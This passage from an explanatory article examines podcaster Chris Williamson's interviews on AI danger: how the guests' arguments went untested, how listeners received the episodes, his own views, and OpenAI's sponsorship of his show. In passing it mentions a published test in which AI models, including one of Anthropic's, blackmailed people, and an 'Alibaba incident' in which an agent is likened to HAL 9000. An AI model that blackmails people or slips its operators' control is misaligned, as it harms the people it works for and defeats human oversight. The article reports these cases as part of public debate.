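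Several standard objections never came up with Harris. Williamson didn't ask how contrived the blackmail test was, or whether automation might create new kinds of work as it has before. He didn't ask how a pause would harm people with diseases that AI might help to cure, although Bostrom has emphasized that harm. He also didn't bring up the argument, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", that institutions take decades to adopt powerful inventions and so have time to adapt. Harris's story of boards and generals replacing themselves with AI depends on rapid adoption. Williamson came close to this objection when he observed that ideas can take generations to spread, but he was asking whether governments could keep up with AI, not whether AI itself might spread slowly.

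### Reception

The clearest praise came from a post on an online forum where people have discussed Yudkowsky's ideas for years. Its author called the October 2025 interview the best explanation of the dangers they had seen Yudkowsky give, with sharper analogies and fewer distracting mannerisms, and said Williamson was good at keeping him on track. Only the last point is about Williamson. Keeping a speaker as prone to digression as Yudkowsky focused takes real skill, but it is different from testing his argument.

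One reader replied that the whole interview didn't seem worth the time and asked for just the new analogies. Someone then posted quotations that an AI had extracted from the transcript, and another commenter said most of the analogies came from Yudkowsky's book. These readers already knew the case well, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the interview came across to the people Williamson is unusually able to reach, who may have been hearing it for the first time.

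Published criticism of the AI episodes is hard to find, perhaps because few critics review individual podcast interviews. *Hub of misinformation* (prolific56, 2024), a harsh listener review on Apple Podcasts, mainly accuses Williamson of denigrating women when he says he will discuss men's problems. It doesn't mention AI, and it says he is "only 30" when he was about 36. A 2019 listener review on the same page praises the effort he puts into his questions, but it was written more than four years before the first of the AI interviews.

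## What does Williamson himself think about AI danger?

Williamson takes the danger from AI seriously and doubts that companies or governments will hold back unless something forces them to. He stated his views most fully in the Harris interview, recorded in Austin in March 2026 and published on 2 April. He did not tell Harris how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or which policy he would support.

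Much else that he says on air is poor evidence of what he believes. He called the argument about AI replacing workers "your position" when he summarised it, and he offered Harris the choice between a totalitarian world and human extinction as a hypothetical. Episode titles are poor evidence too, because "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All" is Yudkowsky's conclusion and titles also have to attract viewers on YouTube.

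### How he came to the subject

Williamson told Harris he had been interested in AI safety since 2017 or 2018. He listened to the audiobook of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, and said reading it would have been "a little bit more difficult for me". In StationLM's transcript, he says he next became interested in the Future of Humanity Institute, Yudkowsky, the philosopher William MacAskill, the blogger Scott Alexander, and LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded.

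These sources overlap a good deal. MacAskill and Bostrom were both at Oxford, and Alexander wrote for LessWrong before his own blog made him well known. Williamson therefore learned about AI risk largely from one circle, mostly philosophers and writers, in which extinction was already a respectable subject. This may partly explain why he later invited Bostrom and Yudkowsky rather than engineers who build current models.

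He also said that Harris had played "a big part" in drawing him to the subject. That is puzzling, because Harris dates his own move into AI to January 2023. As an example, Williamson recalled that Harris had inspired the seventh or eighth episode of *Modern Wisdom*, a 2018 interview with an inventor of the Light Phone, a handset designed to do very little. This fits Harris's earlier work, since in 2017 he was known for criticising addictive apps. Harris probably made Williamson wary of what technology companies build, and Bostrom's book then gave him a reason to worry about AI in particular.

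Williamson first learned about AI danger through the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous. In it, someone tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Williamson told Harris that the general worry is that a powerful agent with an even slightly imprecise goal produces results nobody wanted. He contrasted this with Harris's fear that people could lose control even if the AI does what it is told.

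Williamson remembers the early discussion of AI risk as socially awkward. Much of the talk around *Superintelligence*, he said, was almost advice on how to raise the subject with friends without being mocked or sounding like "the insane person at Thanksgiving dinner". His interest therefore predates the public excitement over ChatGPT. The earliest of his five interviews on the subject, with Miller, came six years after he listened to the book, when raising it was much less likely to invite mockery.

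### The opinions he gave Harris

Williamson's firmest opinion is about competition. When Harris imagined a world without autoplaying videos, Williamson answered that no individual social media company would ever create it. He later said fixing the problem with AI would take coordination across the whole world and many companies.

One passage of the interview extends this into a full argument that restraint has to come from above users, companies and countries, because users enjoy the product, companies earn money from it, and countries don't want to fall behind. The transcript does not label the speakers, and the two men's words run together here. The account of the incentives is very likely Williamson's, since he had just made the same point about users. The remedy that follows, a global movement for humane technology, sounds more like Harris, whose organisation has "Humane Technology" in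 its name.

This position is uncomfortable for Williamson because he believes that governments almost never give up power once they have it. He called both worldwide surveillance and the uncontrolled spread of dangerous technology extreme versions of something "we definitely don't want". If restraint has to come from above, someone must have the power to impose it, and he didn't tell Harris whom he would trust with that power.

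He also thinks that making a dangerous technology safe takes more ingenuity than inventing it. After Harris described how governments police nuclear weapons, Williamson said that once the bomb was built, 50 other things had to happen for the world to live with it. This is a reasonable reading of nuclear history, although building the bomb took one of the largest industrial projects of its time. For AI, it implies that safety work should start well before the dangerous system exists, as most of his guests believe.

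Anthropic was the only AI company Williamson singled out for criticism. He said its incentives were exactly the same as everyone else's and called its public image "window dressing on the top of a burning house". He borrowed part of the argument from Alexander, whom he considers the best blogger on the planet. In Williamson's retelling, Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to be the Antichrist, because the Antichrist would present itself as on the people's side.

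Companies with the same incentives can still behave differently. Anthropic ran and published the blackmail test that the two men discussed earlier, and its own model had one of the two highest rates of blackmail. A sceptic could reply that publishing embarrassing results gives a company a reputation for candour. Williamson's argument is strongest as a warning that a safety-minded company may be unable to stay that way while racing. Harris agreed that the public should not rely on any one company to be good.

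Williamson also thinks that science fiction has made people less receptive to warnings about AI. He compared its effect to that of COVID-19, which he called a "bad vaccine" because living through it had left people sceptical of what a worse pandemic could do. He said that people who have seen films about rogue machines similarly treat a real warning as a story. He offered no evidence for this, and films may equally have made the danger easier to imagine. Harris, for example, explained the Alibaba incident by comparing the agent to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

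Harris hopes that a shared near-disaster, real or on film, would persuade people to act. But if COVID-19, which killed millions, made people less willing to listen to the next warning, a serious AI accident might do the same. Neither man mentioned this possibility.

His technical opinion was more tentative. He said that LLMs seemed "to be maybe asymptoting out", meaning that their progress was levelling off, and wondered whether AGI would need a new architecture. He may have got the idea from the sceptical Newport, whom he had interviewed a couple of weeks before. Harris leaned towards Dario Amodei's view that more data and computing power might be enough, but granted that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, had a point about how unreliable they are. Wright's July comments to Williamson about AI's fast-growing programming ability count against a plateau, though Williamson could still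 be right that AGI will need a new architecture.

Williamson would not want to give up ChatGPT. He said, "I'd need it. It's very useful to me," and that without AI, people would be worse at repairing a car or making sense of health documents. By contrast, he keeps social media on a second phone, which he calls his "cocaine phone", and said that this had improved his sleep, attention and writing. Using a chatbot is consistent with fearing what its successors might do, but his reluctance to give it up helps to explain why he looks to governments and international agreements rather than to consumers.

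### OpenAI's sponsorship

OpenAI has a commercial relationship with *Modern Wisdom*. Late in the Harris interview, Williamson said that "OpenAI is a partner on this show" and that he had spoken to Sam Altman twice. He said both calls were very brief, and he presumed this was because Altman's time was so valuable to the company. He brought this up to show how little attention the leaders of AI companies can spare for anything except the AI race. He didn't say when the calls took place or what they were about, and busy chief executives keep calls short in any industry.

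"Partner" is a common word for a sponsor in podcasting, and Modern Wisdom's notes to the Wright episode support that reading. The last of five offers in the notes is "Get ChatGPT to explore ideas, solve problems, and learn faster", which follows offers for an electrolyte drink, two supplement companies and a mattress cover. The other four links contain the show's name, which lets a company count the customers a podcast sends it. But the ChatGPT link leads to the ordinary home page, with no discount and no label such as "ad" or "sponsor".

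The same line appears in Modern Wisdom's notes for a light-hearted group conversation with the author Tim Ferriss and two other entrepreneurs, which covered topics including baseball, dating apps and Winston Churchill. OpenAI's advertising was therefore not limited to episodes about AI.

The partnership existed by March 2026, when Williamson mentioned it to Harris. The latest dated evidence of it is the ChatGPT line in the notes to the Wright episode, published on 11 July 2026. Neither source gives a price, a start date or an end date, so it is unclear whether the sponsorship covered the Yudkowsky interview in October 2025 or continued after July 2026.

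The order of events in the Harris interview is the best reason to think the sponsorship matters. Williamson said how much he needed ChatGPT well before he told listeners that its maker, OpenAI, was a partner. He also criticized Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, before the disclosure. Harris had just said that customers were leaving ChatGPT for Anthropic because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and had recommended boycotts of unsafe AI companies. Williamson responded by asking about companies that do the same things as their rivals but have a better public image. It was a good question, and someone with no sponsor could easily have asked it, but listeners could have judged it better if they had already known about the sponsorship.

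The four advertisements he read during the interview were for other companies. A listener who skipped the last part and never opened the notes would not have learned of the connection.

There is also good evidence that OpenAI has not bought gentle treatment. Williamson volunteered the information without prompting from Harris. He said that Anthropic had the same incentives as everybody else, which includes OpenAI, and described the competition between AI companies as a "one-to-rule-them-all race". He also published an interview of more than two hours in which Harris criticised Altman for comparing the cost of running data centres with the cost of raising a human being. According to Modern Wisdom's summary of the earlier interview, Yudkowsky said that immense profit and importance now gave people like Altman a strong incentive to keep building. Yudkowsky's criticism is weaker evidence of independence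 if OpenAI was not yet a sponsor.

Sponsorship could still affect what a host leaves out. Williamson did not ask Harris about any of OpenAI's own decisions, but he also left out many other obvious questions, some of which would have helped the AI companies' case. The money is unlikely to have changed his basic view, because he has long been interested in the subject and is willing to broadcast the companies' harshest critics. Clearly disclosing the sponsorship at the start of each AI episode would take little effort and let listeners judge its influence for themselves.

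### Has he changed his mind?

Williamson asked Harris twice whether he would pause the development of new models, but never said what he would do himself. He believes AI requires global coordination, but that is compatible with a treaty, inspections, liability laws or Harris's popular movement. His emotional reaction was clearer. He called the Alibaba story "fucking terrifying", and at the end told Harris, "You're terrifying, but I'm glad that you're in the world". Someone that frightened could still think extinction either likely or unlikely, since even a one-in-twenty chance would frighten most people.

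His appearances on Joe Rogan's show add little. In March 2025, according to Speak AI's *#2293*, he and Rogan were discussing how frauds use technical language, and Williamson observed that people treat complex language and fluency as signs of truth and insight. He risks the same mistake whenever an articulate guest describes an experiment he can't check. A summary of his November 2025 appearance on the Joe Rogan Experience mentions "the allure of AI" but gives more attention to mental health, politics and the downsides of success.

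He returned in August 2026, and they talked more about AI. Shortform's *#2544* lists AI-generated disinformation, the possibility of conscious AI and the risks of rapid development among the subjects. It attributes the discussion to both men together, so it is better evidence that Williamson was still interested in AI than of what he thought about it.

Williamson's opinion on cooperation between countries seems to have stayed the same. He was doubtful about it with Harris in March and again with Wright in the episode published in July. He may have changed his mind about LLMs levelling off, since he asked Wright whether the singularity, the point at which AI improves too fast for people to follow, is close. But he could have asked that while still expecting a plateau.
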